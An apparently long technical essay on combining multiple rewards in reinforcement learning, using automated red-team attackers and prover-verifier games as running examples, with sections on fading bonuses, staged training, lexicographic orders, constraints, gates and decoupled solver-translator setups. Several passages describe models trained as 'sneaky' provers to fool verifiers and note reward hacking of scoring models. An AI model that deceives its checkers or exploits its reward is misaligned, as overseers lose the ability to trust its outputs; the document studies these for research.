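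Recent models can resist some deception without any such training. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to graduate-level science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 6.1% of them, or 9.1% when Sonnet was told that its opponent was smaller and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. If an untrained verifier is this hard to fool, a designer might get useful checking without the tax. But Sonnet was only following a prompt, whereas the sneaky provers in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment had thousands of training steps to find a verifier's weaknesses.

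## Staging the rewards over time

Kirchner and colleagues' prover was trained on correctness and legibility at the same time, and it ended up less accurate than a prover trained on correctness alone. But many auxiliary rewards are useful during only part of training. An attacker needs feedback on its prompts mainly while its attacks rarely work, and a readable solution is of little use until it is also correct. Designers can therefore fade a bonus to zero, train the main objective first and reward style at the end, or train the two players in alternating rounds so that each faces a fixed opponent for a while.

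### Fading a bonus to zero

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to compete in four physical games, including sumo wrestling and a penalty shoot-out. In sumo, the winner gained 1,000 points at the end and the loser lost 1,000. An untrained humanoid falls over long before it can win, so the result alone gave the agents almost nothing to learn from.

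The researchers therefore added an exploration reward at every step for basics such as staying upright and moving towards the ball. The reward at step t was

r_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·R_t

Here s_t is the exploration reward, and R_t is the result of the game, which counts only at the final step. The weight α falls linearly to zero over 500 training iterations, or 1,000 for the shoot-out. This usually took 10–15% of training, and after that the result was the only reward.

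A humanoid wrestler earned 5 points for each step it stayed upright. When α was 0.9, standing for 22 steps was worth as much as a win, ignoring discounting. That rose to 200 steps when α was 0.5 and 1,800 when it was 0.1.

Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that received the full exploration reward on top of the contest reward throughout training. At intervals, they played the two kinds of agent against each other, averaging over 800 games each time. The agents trained with the fade won by a clear margin in sumo and on both sides of the shoot-out, though the paper gives the win rates only in plots.

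With a permanent bonus, the wrestlers learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and the goalkeepers learned to stay upright but not to defend. The kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and a goalkeeper trained with a bonus that faded out could easily stop them.

The permanent exploration bonus was probably better than none but worse than a temporary one. It did not crowd out the main objective in the strict sense, because agents with no bonus could not start learning at all. Some of the difference between the permanent and temporary bonuses may also come from the opponents. If the agents with a permanent bonus practised against one another, they had weaker partners to learn from.

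Fading out a bonus makes sense if the bonus teaches something the contest requires and success will be common enough to sustain training without it. Wrestlers have to stand before they can win, and an attacker has to aim at the right target, which Bullwinkel and colleagues reward early on. Fluency is different because the designer wants it in the finished attacks, and an attacker no longer rewarded for it may go back to producing gibberish.

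A partial fade suits such rewards better. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to call software tools, lowers the maximum reward for correct format by a third during training and raises the maximum for correct tool calls by half, so correct format can still earn a reward at the end.

### Removing the bonus too late

A habit can outlast the bonus that produced it. Against the improved defender in the earlier example, policy A succeeds 5% of the time and the more fluent policy B succeeds 0.5% of the time, so A is better once the fluency bonus has gone. For an attacker that chooses between the two, and without division by the spread, the average push towards A is proportional to

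x(1 − x)(0.05 − 0.005)

where x is the share of prompts that come from A. If the attacker still uses A half the time, this is about 0.011. If A has shrunk to 1% of its prompts, it is about 0.00045, or 25 times weaker, and an attacker that never samples A gets no push at all. Wang's slower schedule failed in much this way, because the agents had given up on the tasks before the bonus became small.

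Group normalisation makes the timing harder to control. In a group where every attempt fails and only the bonus varies, normalisation cancels the bonus's weight, so lowering the weight has almost no effect until it is close to zero. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and in Wang's experiments this constant was 0.000001. The bonus loses half its effect only when its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores falls to the value of this constant.

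For the four fluency scores in the earlier example, that happens at a weight of about 0.0000045. If the designer lowers the weight linearly from 0.1 to zero over 500 updates, it is still 0.0002 after 499 updates, and the bonus still has almost its full effect on an all-fail group. The last update removes the bonus entirely.

Gwak and Ritter show that the weight generally does not cancel if the main reward also varies, so the fade works more as intended when some attempts succeed. Against the improved defender, though, every attempt fails in most groups, so for most of the attacker's training data the gradual fade acts as a sudden switch. Bansal and colleagues used PPO, which does not normalise within such groups, so their success with a gradual fade may not carry over to GRPO.

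The opponent may also have adapted to the player's behaviour under the bonus. If an attacker has spent a long time sending fluent, harmless prompts, the defender has had little practice against real attacks. When the bonus ends, the attacker may suddenly succeed far more often, but some of that rise comes from the defender's lack of practice rather than from a stronger attacker. The kickers that carried the ball probably had the same problem in reverse, because their goalkeeper had learned only to stay upright and so put no pressure on them to stop.

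### Adding style at the end

Training on the task first should keep a style reward from dominating while successes are rare. By the time the designer adds the style reward, most groups should contain some successes, so a small weight on it has only a small effect. This approach assumes that the model can learn the style without losing the skill.

DeepSeek staged the rewards for its reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the second and last stage of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added general instructions and preference rewards only in the final 400. The preference rewards came from models that scored responses for helpfulness and safety. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that training with these rewards for more steps may lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit errors in the scoring. It plots a run in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on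 Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, falls.

The plot has no matching run without the preference reward, so it cannot show how much of the fall that reward caused.

Over the whole last stage, the model improved greatly on tests of user preference and lost nothing on the reasoning tests:

| Test | Before the last stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (user preference) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
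| ArenaHard (user preference) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |

But during the final 400 steps, the model still earned rewards for correct answers to reasoning problems alongside the style rewards, which probably protected its reasoning skills. The developers had also already started rewarding format and consistent language before then. DeepSeek's results therefore support a short preference stage that keeps the main reward, but they don't show that the same preference rewards would have done harm at the beginning.

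For a direct comparison we have to turn to simulated robots. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, divided the reward into a task part and a behaviour part, which covered qualities like smooth movement and low effort:

r = (1 − w)·r_task + w·r_behaviour

One group of robots trained on the full reward from the start. The other trained with the auxiliary reward's weight, w, at 0 until it had learned the task, and w then rose gradually to its final value. With a final weight of 0.25, robot arms completed 62.1% of their tasks when trained on the full reward from the start and 97.6% when they learned the task first. For a mobile robot, learning the task first raised the success rate, averaged over several weights, from 52.4% to 65.8%.

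The timing of the switch mattered little as long as the robot had enough time to learn first. On five tasks, results were similar whether the switch came after 500,000 steps, after a million, or when an automatic rule detected readiness. Switching after 250,000 steps was worse but still better than using the full reward from the start. A sudden switch did about as well as one spread over 200,000 steps.

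Staging did not make up for a badly chosen weight. When the final weight on behaviour was 0.75, the robot arms ended up almost never succeeding under either method. Staging can help a model discover a good policy, but the final reward still determines which policy is best, and a robot can score well on smoothness by hardly moving. Freitag and colleagues also cite an earlier study of autonomous trucks that found staged rewards largely ineffective.

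The robots had no opponent, so their case is easier than red teaming. Their tasks were equally difficult in both phases, but a defender that keeps learning makes the attacker's successes rarer, so a fluency weight that is safe when it is introduced can become unsafe later. Freitag and colleagues also reused attempts from before the switch, recalculating their rewards with the new weight. This made training steadier, but it works only with algorithms that can learn from old attempts, and GRPO normally uses fresh ones.

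Changing a harmful reward over time can make it more harmful. *ToolRL* (2025) added a reward for long reasoning while training models to use tools. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 46.2% without the reward and 33.2% with it, and its reasoning grew longer, so this meets the definition of crowding out. With a length reward that changed during training, the model scored 28.5%. The effect was smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, which fell from 53.0% to 48.9% with the fixed reward and 48.2% with the changing one.

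Some developers reverse the order and train on the task last. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a model that learned from human preferences before it trained on mathematics and code, and the preference stage brought strong gains on programming problems. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) first shortens a model's reasoning, with a safeguard against losing accuracy, and then improves accuracy at the shorter length. With the task last, no later stage can erode task performance, but the style learned earlier is at risk.

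### What a late stage can erase

Every stage updates the same weights, so a later stage can undo what an earlier one taught. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, tested this by training a 3.7-billion-parameter model on five skills in two ways. One version mixed all five skills in every batch, while the other trained them one after another, with almost exactly the same total amount of training on each skill.

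Mixed training raised the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 2.5 to 4.5 points. Training in sequence left the score 6.1 to 6.5 points below where it started, even though mathematics was the fourth skill and only 22 of the 200 batches came after it. Code and mathematics are separate skills, and a reward for style might interfere less, but the result is still a good reason to keep some of the main reward in every later stage.

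A designer who tests only the newest skill will miss losses in earlier ones. In *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), training two skills in separate blocks instead of mixing them made no detectable difference to the skill trained second. Mixing gave a clearly better combined score, and 76% of the difference came from the first skill, which later training had overwritten when the skills were trained separately.

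The loss may be partly reversible at first. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) followed a model trained with GRPO through the first 20 updates on a new task. When the model's unaided score on an earlier task first reached zero, it could still do that task 84% of the time if it received a cue indicating which skill to use. Further training reduced the score with the cue to 58%. For an attacker in a late style stage, an equivalent check would be to name a tactic it used earlier and see whether it can still carry it out. If it can, a short return to the main objective might restore the skill.

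Some forgetting happens without any change of reward. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) found that a model later stopped reliably solving 15.3% of the problems it had mastered by step 200 of ordinary GRPO training. Occasionally revisiting mastered problems reduced this to 11.5%. A fair comparison for a late style stage is therefore a model trained for the same number of extra steps without the style reward. If the model is compared only with its earlier checkpoint, ordinary forgetting will be wrongly attributed to the style reward.

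### Alternating rounds

When the attacker and defender learn at the same time, a designer cannot easily tell whether a bonus made the attacker less successful or the defender improved. Training them in alternating rounds removes this ambiguity, because if the defender stays fixed while the attacker trains, a falling success rate has to come from the attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues train this way, as do Kirchner and colleagues with their prover and verifier. The designer can also change the rewards between rounds, for example by dropping a bonus once attacks begin to work.

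This approach assumes that beating the current opponent is a fair measure of progress. But a long round can teach the attacker to exploit one defender's quirks, or put it so far ahead that the defender fails at everything in the next round. Bansal and colleagues saw both problems in their games, although their agents trained simultaneously. When agents faced only the latest version of their opponent, one side sometimes pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Over long runs, agents also became too specialised in beating their training partner.

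To prevent overspecialisation, the researchers trained several agents at once and drew opponents from the whole group, which helped humanoid wrestlers but made little difference to four-legged "ants". To stop one side from pulling too far ahead, they drew each opponent at random from saved earlier versions. In sumo, they compared four ways of drawing these versions and then matched the resulting agents against one another:

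| Opponents during training | Humanoid win rate | Ant win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent 20% of versions | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| All versions | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version of the opponent was the worst choice for both the humanoid and the four-legged ant. The best choice differed between them, perhaps because an early humanoid falls over by itself, so its opponent learns little, while an early ant is still hard to push out of a small ring. A defender that starts as a capable language model is probably more like the ant, so its old versions should remain useful to train against.

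Training against old opponents also helps when a bonus ends, because an attacker that has to beat defenders from before and after the change can't rely on one defender's lack of practice. But alternating rounds don't adjust the bonus itself, so a designer has to recheck its weight each time the defender improves.

### Choosing the moment

A fixed number of steps is a poor guide to when to switch. Wang expected the prediction reward to make the smallest model collapse first and the largest last. The smallest did collapse first, with success reaching zero at step 30, but the largest collapsed at step 65, before the middle one at step 85. A switch timed for one model could have come too late for another.

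Freitag and colleagues prefer to start the second phase once the task reward has levelled off and is at least 1.5 times that of a random policy. They require this minimum because the reward is also flat for an agent that has learned nothing. Rules based on fixed performance targets were less dependable. On a swimming task, the robot never reached the targets, so the second phase never began.

In adversarial training, a flat success rate can also mean that both players are improving at the same pace, so this rule needs a success rate measured against outside defenders. The share of all-fail groups is just as important in deciding when to remove a bonus. With groups of eight, half the groups contain a success once the attacker succeeds about 8% of the time, and nine in ten do once it reaches 25%. Removing the bonus much earlier may leave the attacker with almost nothing to learn from, while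 waiting too long gives the habit time to form.

Wang also tested an alarm for impending collapse. It went off when the agent's outputs had become less random, its predictions were at least 95% accurate and its episodes lasted at least 95% of the maximum length. It went off before all three test collapses, by 73, 53 and 13 steps, and gave at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. The thresholds are specific to those agents, but an attacker might show a similar pattern of near-perfect fluency, shrinking variety and hardly any successes. The shortest warning was only 13 steps, so the check would have to run often.

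The designer also has to decide when to stop a late stage. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which trains small models on one kind of negotiation after another, tests saved versions on every kind trained on so far and keeps the one with the best average score. Training on one kind sometimes improved performance on another and sometimes badly damaged it. An average can hide that damage because a large gain in style can outweigh a loss of skill, as in a weighted sum. A safer rule is to set a minimum score for the main objective and pick the version with the best style from those that meet it.

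## Ranking the objectives: strict order, constraints and gates

A designer can rank the objectives after training by picking the best-styled version of a model from those that meet a minimum on the main objective. The designer can also build the ranking into training, so that a gain in style cannot freely make up for a drop in success. A strict order is the most direct way, and constraints and gates are looser ones.

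### Strict order and the problem of ties

A lexicographic order works like alphabetical order in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. To find the best policy, we keep the available policies with the highest score on the first objective. Among these, we keep those with the highest score on the second, and continue down the list.

In the earlier example, an attacker could learn policy A (20% success, fluency 0.40), policy C (10%, 0.65) or policy B (2%, 0.95). If success ranks strictly above fluency, A is the best policy. A would still be best if C succeeded 19.9% of the time, because fluency only breaks exact ties.

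Measured scores rarely tie. If two policies both have a true success rate of 20% and the designer tests each on 200 prompts, their measured rates will be equal only about 5% of the time. With a judge that gives graded scores, they will almost never be equal. When the scores differ, chance decides which policy looks more successful, and fluency has no influence.

One remedy is to treat small differences as ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines the order with a tolerance, so that each step retains every policy whose score is within a chosen distance of the best. With a tolerance of 12 percentage points on success, A and C tie, and C is selected because it is more fluent. No fixed weight in a weighted sum could select C.

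An older remedy caps the first objective. Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a hungry donkey between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, a thief may take the other, so it guards both and starves. They count food only up to the amount the donkey needs to survive. All policies that keep it alive then tie on food, and the best of them is the one that loses the fewest plates.

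With a cap of 8% on the attacker's success rate, A and C tie and C wins again. But the two remedies behave very differently once the defender improves and every success rate falls to a quarter of what it was:

| Rule | Winner against the original defender | Winner against the improved defender |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, fluency weight 0.2 | A | B |
| Strict order | A | A |
| Tolerance of 12 points | C | B |
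| Cap at 8% | C | A |
| Tolerance of 60% of the best rate | C | C |

A tolerance of 12 points is now larger than any success rate the attacker can reach, so all three policies tie and the nearly useless B wins. The cap fails more safely, because no policy reaches 8% and the most successful one wins outright. A proportional tolerance, which Skalse and colleagues suggest for rewards of unknown scale, works best here because it shrinks with the success rates.

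*LPPG-RL* (2025) makes the related criticism that earlier lexicographic methods use thresholds that depend on reward scale and need repeated tuning. An opponent that keeps learning makes this worse, since a threshold that suits the first round may be wrong by the third.

### Training under a strict order

Skalse and colleagues give two kinds of algorithm. In the first, the agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring for each objective. It discards any action whose estimate for the first objective is below the best by more than the tolerance, then filters the remaining actions by the second objective in the same way, and so on. Gabor and colleagues' algorithm is the special case where the tolerance is zero.

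The agent provably converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, it keeps trying every action in every state, and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions. (Presumably this gap excludes exact ties, or the lower objectives would never matter.) Designers usually can't know the gap in advance. With a larger tolerance τ, the agent may lose up to τ/(1 − γ) of the first reward, where γ is the discount factor, because it can give up a little at every step. For γ = 0.99, that is 100 times the tolerance.

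A language model has too many possible responses to filter one by one, so the second kind of algorithm suits it better. This algorithm improves the first objective, and improves the second only while the first stays within the tolerance of the level it has reached. It trains all the objectives at once, with slower learning rates for the lower-ranked ones. If the underlying algorithm would find a local optimum for a single reward, the ordered version finds a local lexicographic optimum. The detailed proofs cover simple models in an environment with fixed rules, an assumption that fails when the defender keeps learning.

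A weakness of strict order is that when every policy does equally badly on the first objective, the second objective decides between them. This happened in an experiment by Skalse and colleagues, in which an agent had to drive through a busy intersection, with avoiding collisions as the first objective and reaching its destination as the second. Every algorithm caused about as many collisions as random driving, but the ordered ones still got better at reaching the destination. The researchers describe this as failing gracefully. In red teaming it would be the original problem again, because an attacker that cannot beat the defender would learn to write polished attacks that fail.

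Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, avoid this by using teacher models to guide the student on failed attempts. They worked with a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and ranked correctness first, quality of reasoning second and conciseness third. Before the main training, they trained one specialist model for the first two objectives and another for conciseness. During the main training, the student model writes solutions, and each one goes to the specialist for the first requirement it fails. A wrong solution always goes to the reasoning specialist, however long it is, and the student learns to imitate that specialist's token probabilities. The student therefore gets guidance on correctness even when every solution in a group is wrong.

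They compared this with weighted sums that normalise each reward before adding, and with a gate that pays for reasoning and conciseness only when the answer is correct:

| Training | Accuracy | Share of the specialist's gain in conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.711 | 0% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.559 | 356% |
| Weighted sum, correctness weighted 25 times | 0.700 | 91% |
| Gate, equal weights | about 0.734 | 49% |
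| Strict order | 0.745 | 47% |

With equal weights, the average solution shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200 and accuracy fell by 15 points, which nearly meets the definition of crowding out. The reasoning specialist, which started from the same model and had the same number of updates but no separate reward for conciseness, reached 0.744. The gap between the gate and the strict order is small enough to be due to chance.

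With five ranked objectives and four specialists, the student kept 91% of the possible gain in accuracy, but its scores for checking its work and for efficient reasoning ended slightly below the original model's. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order can neglect the lowest-ranked objectives. Their specialists also stay fixed. If a specialist attacker were trained against one defender, its attacks would stop working as the defender learned, but the student would still imitate them.

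### A floor and a moving weight

A constraint asks for enough of one objective and as much as possible of another. For example, the attacker might maximise fluency subject to a floor of 8% on its success rate. Training turns this into a weighted sum in which the weight on success, λ, keeps moving:

reward = fluency + λ × success

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (0.08 − measured success rate))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose λ is 1, η is 10, and the attacker is using policy B, which succeeds 2% of the time. That rate is 0.06 below the floor, so the update adds 0.6 and λ becomes 1.6. Three more such updates bring λ to 3.4. Policy A now earns 0.40 + 3.4 × 0.20 = 1.08 on average, and B earns 0.95 + 3.4 × 0.02 = 1.02, so an attacker that always finds the best policy switches to A.

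But A exceeds the floor by 0.12, which lowers λ by 1.2, to 2.2, and makes B the best policy again. From then on the attacker repeats a cycle of two updates on B and one on A. Its success rate averages exactly 8%, as the designer asked. It never uses C, because at each update it still maximises a weighted sum.

Real models change gradually, so they don't necessarily jump back and forth like this. But Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that the method guarantees convergence only for the averages over training, not for the final policy. The waves in *DiveR-CT*'s success rate may be a milder form of the same cycle.

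Group normalisation can also disable the moving weight λ, because when every sample in a group fails, fluency has its full influence whatever λ is. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) analyses a more general version of this problem. When the rewards are summed before normalisation, changing one constraint weight changes the spread that the whole sum is divided by, which shifts the influence of all the other rewards.

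They instead normalise each reward separately and combine the results with weights that add up to 1. Suppose repeated failures have raised the weight on success to 0.9, leaving 0.1 for fluency. The most fluent prompt in the earlier group of four failures then gets an advantage of 0.13 instead of 1.34. The constraint weakens the fluency signal when attacks stop working, which is when a fixed weight does the most harm. Girgis and colleagues report that this version satisfied its constraints better in a small grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, with equal or better task performance.

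### A floor set by a second learner

A bonus for exploring a video game resembles a novelty reward for attackers and can distract an agent in the same way. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, using a small maze with the goal at the top. They scattered dots along the bottom corridor and changed their positions in every episode, so the dots always looked new. An agent with an exploration bonus went after the dots and did worse than an agent rewarded only for the goal.

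They then tested the bonus on 61 Atari games. It helped greatly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, and hurt in *James Bond*. Overall, an agent with the bonus had a 0.49 probability of outscoring one trained on the game score alone, so the bonus gave no overall advantage. No single bonus weight worked well across the games they examined.

Their remedy makes the absence of crowding out a constraint by requiring the agent with the bonus to earn as much task reward as the best agent without it. Since nobody knows the best possible score, they train a second policy on the task reward alone and use its performance as the minimum. The task reward has a weight of 1 + α, and α increases when the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than the second policy and decreases when it earns more.

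With this constraint, the probability of outscoring an agent trained only on the game score rose to 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67). The probability of outscoring an agent whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule was 0.59. In most games α rose during training, as it would under a fading schedule, but in some it fell. In *Carnival*, the agent's score jumped late in training as the bonus regained influence, so a fixed schedule would have removed the bonus too early. Gains were less consistent with a different exploration bonus, so the method may still need some tuning.

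This kind of floor would suit adversarial training because it adjusts to the opponent. When the defender improves, the attacker trained on success alone also succeeds less often, which lowers the floor. However, Chen and colleagues tested it only in games with fixed rules. Their two policies also share part of a network and learn from each other's attempts, which works only while they behave alike. If both attackers fail every time, neither is behind, so the constraint puts no limit on the bonus. That is sensible when the bonus rewards exploration, since the attacker needs to find something new, but it would let a fluency bonus dominate training.

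### Which objective should have the floor

An objective with a required minimum takes priority until the model reaches that minimum. Requiring a minimum level of fluency therefore ranks fluency above success up to that point, even if the designer considers success the main objective.

Sometimes it is best to set targets for both rewards instead of maximising either. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for resembling a reference reply and another for matching its intent. Maximising either reward raised a separate evaluation score at first and then lowered it. They used these turning points as targets and trained the model to stay as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while meeting them. One version treated the targets as minimums, while another required the model to hit them exactly and allowed a constraint weight to become negative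 to push an overshooting reward back down.

Both versions scored higher than training with fixed weights, even though the fixed weights had been chosen with just as many preliminary runs. The exact version also held up better when training lasted three times as long, but it needed good targets. When the targets were 10% too low, performance levelled off early, and when they were 10% too high, the model went past the point where the rewards were useful. The study is modest evidence because it used one small model, two rewards and automatic evaluation. Even so, it is better to set a target for a score that becomes misleading when pushed too far than to maximise it.

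For an attacker, this favours a floor on success when the judge is easy to fool, which is how *DiveR-CT* uses it. If the judge is reliable, a floor on fluency has a big advantage, because the defender cannot affect it. With a fluency floor of 0.6, policies B and C qualify, and C is the more successful of the two against either defender. The attacker keeps trying to succeed as much as it can, however rare success becomes. (An attacker trained with a moving weight may still mix A and B to meet the floor on average.)

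A floor on success can become unreachable. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) states the standard convergence result for constraint weights, which roughly assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. Against the improved defender, even policy A succeeds only 5% of the time, so no policy meets a floor of 8%. The constraint weight λ then grows without limit, rising by at least 0.3 at every update.

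At first this does what the designer would want. Once λ passes about 12.2, A becomes and remains the best policy, and the attacker effectively trains on success alone. But a limit on λ can prevent this. If the maximum were 10, B would remain the best policy indefinitely. *DiveR-CT* also caps λ at 10, but its scores are on a different scale, so B need not win there.

A weight that has grown very large is also slow to come down. Suppose λ reaches 42 and the designer then lowers the floor to 4%. Policy A exceeds the new floor by only one percentage point, so λ falls by 0.1 per update and needs about 300 updates before fluency matters again. Moskovitz and colleagues encountered a smaller version of this problem and found that removing most of the momentum from the weight updates helped.

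An unreachable floor on an auxiliary reward is much worse. If the designer requires more novelty than the attacker can produce, the weight on novelty keeps rising until success, the main objective, hardly counts. Designers should therefore set modest floors and check that the starting model can reach them.

Most of this theory assumes that the environment does not act against the learner. Mannor and Shimkin, in *The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, instead model the pursuit of several goals as a game against an opponent who may act arbitrarily. In such a game, a floor is safe only if the learner can reach it whatever the opponent does. For an attacker facing a capable defender, the highest such floor may be close to zero. When training in alternating rounds, it is more practical to measure how often an attacker rewarded only for success succeeds against the frozen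 defender, and to set the floor at some fraction of that rate.

### Gates

A gate pays the auxiliary reward only when the main objective has been met. For an attacker with a fluency weight of w:

reward = 1 + w × fluency, if the attack succeeds

reward = 0, if it fails

With the gate, a fluent failure gets no reward. At w = 0.2, the average rewards are 0.20 × 1.08 = 0.216 for policy A, 0.113 for C and 0.024 for B. When the defender improves, all three rewards fall to a quarter and their order stays the same. Without the gate, the same bonus weight gave B the highest average reward after the defender improved.

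A gate also limits how much success the attacker can give up for fluency. If fluency lies between 0 and 1, every successful attack earns between 1 and 1 + w, so one policy can beat another only if its success rate is at least 1/(1 + w) of the other's. With w = 0.2, the best policy gives up at most a sixth of the achievable successes, however strong the defender is. Multiplying success by fluency also gives failures zero reward, but it doesn't impose this limit. Under that rule, a policy with a fluency of 0.95 would beat A with only 42% of A's success rate.

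Jang and colleagues' results suggest that gates help in practice. When all the rewards had equal weight, accuracy was much higher with the gate than without it, although the two runs may also have differed in how they normalised the rewards. The gate in Kirchner and colleagues' prover–verifier game did less well, but their comparison was about the strength of the verifier.

However, a gated reward gives no guidance to an attacker that never succeeds. An attacker that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would learn nothing from more than 99% of its groups of eight, because they would contain no successes. Designers most want shaping at this stage, so it makes sense to gate rewards for qualities that matter only in a working attack, such as fluency and brevity, and to leave ungated any reward that measures progress towards success.

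Another option is to open the gate early in training and close it later, but the formula needs care. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains models to propose scientific ideas and scores each idea against five primary and four secondary criteria. An idea that meets at least four primary criteria earns one point for each primary criterion it meets, and any other idea earns one point for each criterion it meets of either kind. The aim is to give more feedback early on and then concentrate on the primary criteria. The reward is meant to be lexicographic, but under this formula an idea that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones earns 7, while one that meets all five primary criteria earns only 5.

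### When every attempt passes the gate

Gates have a second weakness at the other extreme. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction-following and writing, with a gated length reward for each task. Writing also had a gated quality score from another model. When they removed all the gated rewards, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose from 41.3 to about 49.2, while its writing score fell from 62.3 to about 57.0. The other two models showed the same pattern, so gating the length reward had not stopped it from crowding out mathematics.

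Most of the damage came from problems that the model could already solve. If all eight answers in a group are correct, they have all passed the gate and only length distinguishes them. An answer that is a few words too long can then be penalised more than a wrong answer to a harder problem. If seven of the eight have the same length score and the other scores 0.01 lower, that answer gets a combined score of −2.47 after normalisation. In a group with four correct answers of equal length score and four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only −1.87.

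Two policies can give equally correct answers to one problem and still differ in accuracy on others. Rewarding the shorter of two correct answers can therefore reduce overall accuracy, even though it seems consistent with a strict order that ranks correctness above length. The model probably learned to be brief on easy problems and carried the habit over to hard ones, where it needed the space to reason.

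Leng and colleagues correct the normalised auxiliary scores before adding them to the main score. When one response beats another on the main objective but has a lower auxiliary score, they average the conflicting auxiliary scores so that the auxiliary cannot reverse the order. They also give the same auxiliary score to all responses with full marks on the main objective. Length can still add to the difference between right and wrong answers, but it cannot rank one right answer above another.

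With both corrections, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.8 in mathematics and 68.6 in writing. On all three models, the average over 15 benchmarks was more than four points higher than with the uncorrected gated rewards. The first correction improved writing, and the second produced the gain in mathematics. The writing gains were smaller when a different judge scored the responses. One of the three models did better at mathematics and code without gated rewards.

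Simpler changes did not work as well. Halving the weights of the gated rewards recovered much less of the lost mathematics score than removing them did. Removing the division by the spread had prevented collapse in Wang's agents, but here it still left the mathematics score more than six points below training without the gated rewards. Whenever every answer was right, the model could still learn only from length.

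An attacker would face the same situation against a weak defender, or on requests that the defender always mishandles. A red team might welcome the pressure to write more fluently there, since those attacks already work. But the attacker might also become more polite on requests where the defender is strong, and the resulting drop in success would show up only if the success rate were measured separately on those requests.

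## Separating the rewards

Strict orders, constraints and gates change how much each reward counts, but most of them still combine the rewards into one update of one model. Researchers use the term "decoupling" for methods that keep the rewards apart, although these methods separate different things. Some give each reward its own model. Others train one model but apply each reward only to the part of the output it concerns. A third group applies every reward to the whole output but scales each one separately before adding them.

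### A solver and a translator

The ordinary prover–verifier game trains one model both to solve problems and to make its solutions easy to check. This reduces the model's accuracy, a loss called the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee divide the work between two models. They first train a solver only for correct answers and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions for the verifier.

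The translator has two roles. In the faithful role, it has to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it has to convince the verifier of a wrong answer, and it is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it. The verifier learns from both kinds of rewrite. A rewrite counts as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, whether or not that answer is right.

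Kim and Lee prove that, when the verifier commits to its strategy first, the game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and its rewrites are checkable. Checkable means that the verifier accepts correct rewrites and never accepts wrong solutions. The translator doesn't have to be correct, since a faithful translator presents the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and the verifier then rejects it.

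The solver answered 56.9% of the test problems correctly with its translator, compared with 57.0% on its own and 22.3% for the ordinary game. The first two figures were almost bound to be close, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's answer and an instruction to end with it. No people judged whether the rewrites became easier to check, but Kim and Lee observed that they generally became shorter and more structured. The sneaky translator also needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

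One of their published examples is less encouraging. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver works out 126 for today and adds 42 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator lists 42 and 126, then gives the answer as 168. The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps but ends with 126. The faithful version is short, but it leaves out the addition, which is the only step that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

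A faithful answer also doesn't guarantee a faithful account of the reasoning. The solver might reach the right answer through two errors that cancel, and the translator could replace them with a sound proof. This is harmless if the reader only wants to know whether the answer is right, since a valid proof establishes that whoever found it. But it misleads a reader who wants to know how the solver works, for example whether it relies on a shortcut that will fail on other problems. The prompt tells the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the final answer.

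The experiment used an old 7-billion-parameter model as both solver and translator. Part of the gap to the ordinary game may also come from the ordinary prover's lack of private reasoning, since the translator reads a complete solution before it writes. A baseline prover that reasons privately before writing its proof would measure how much of the gap this explains. The design does protect the solver's accuracy, because no reward for legibility changes the solver's weights.

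### A separate model for exploration

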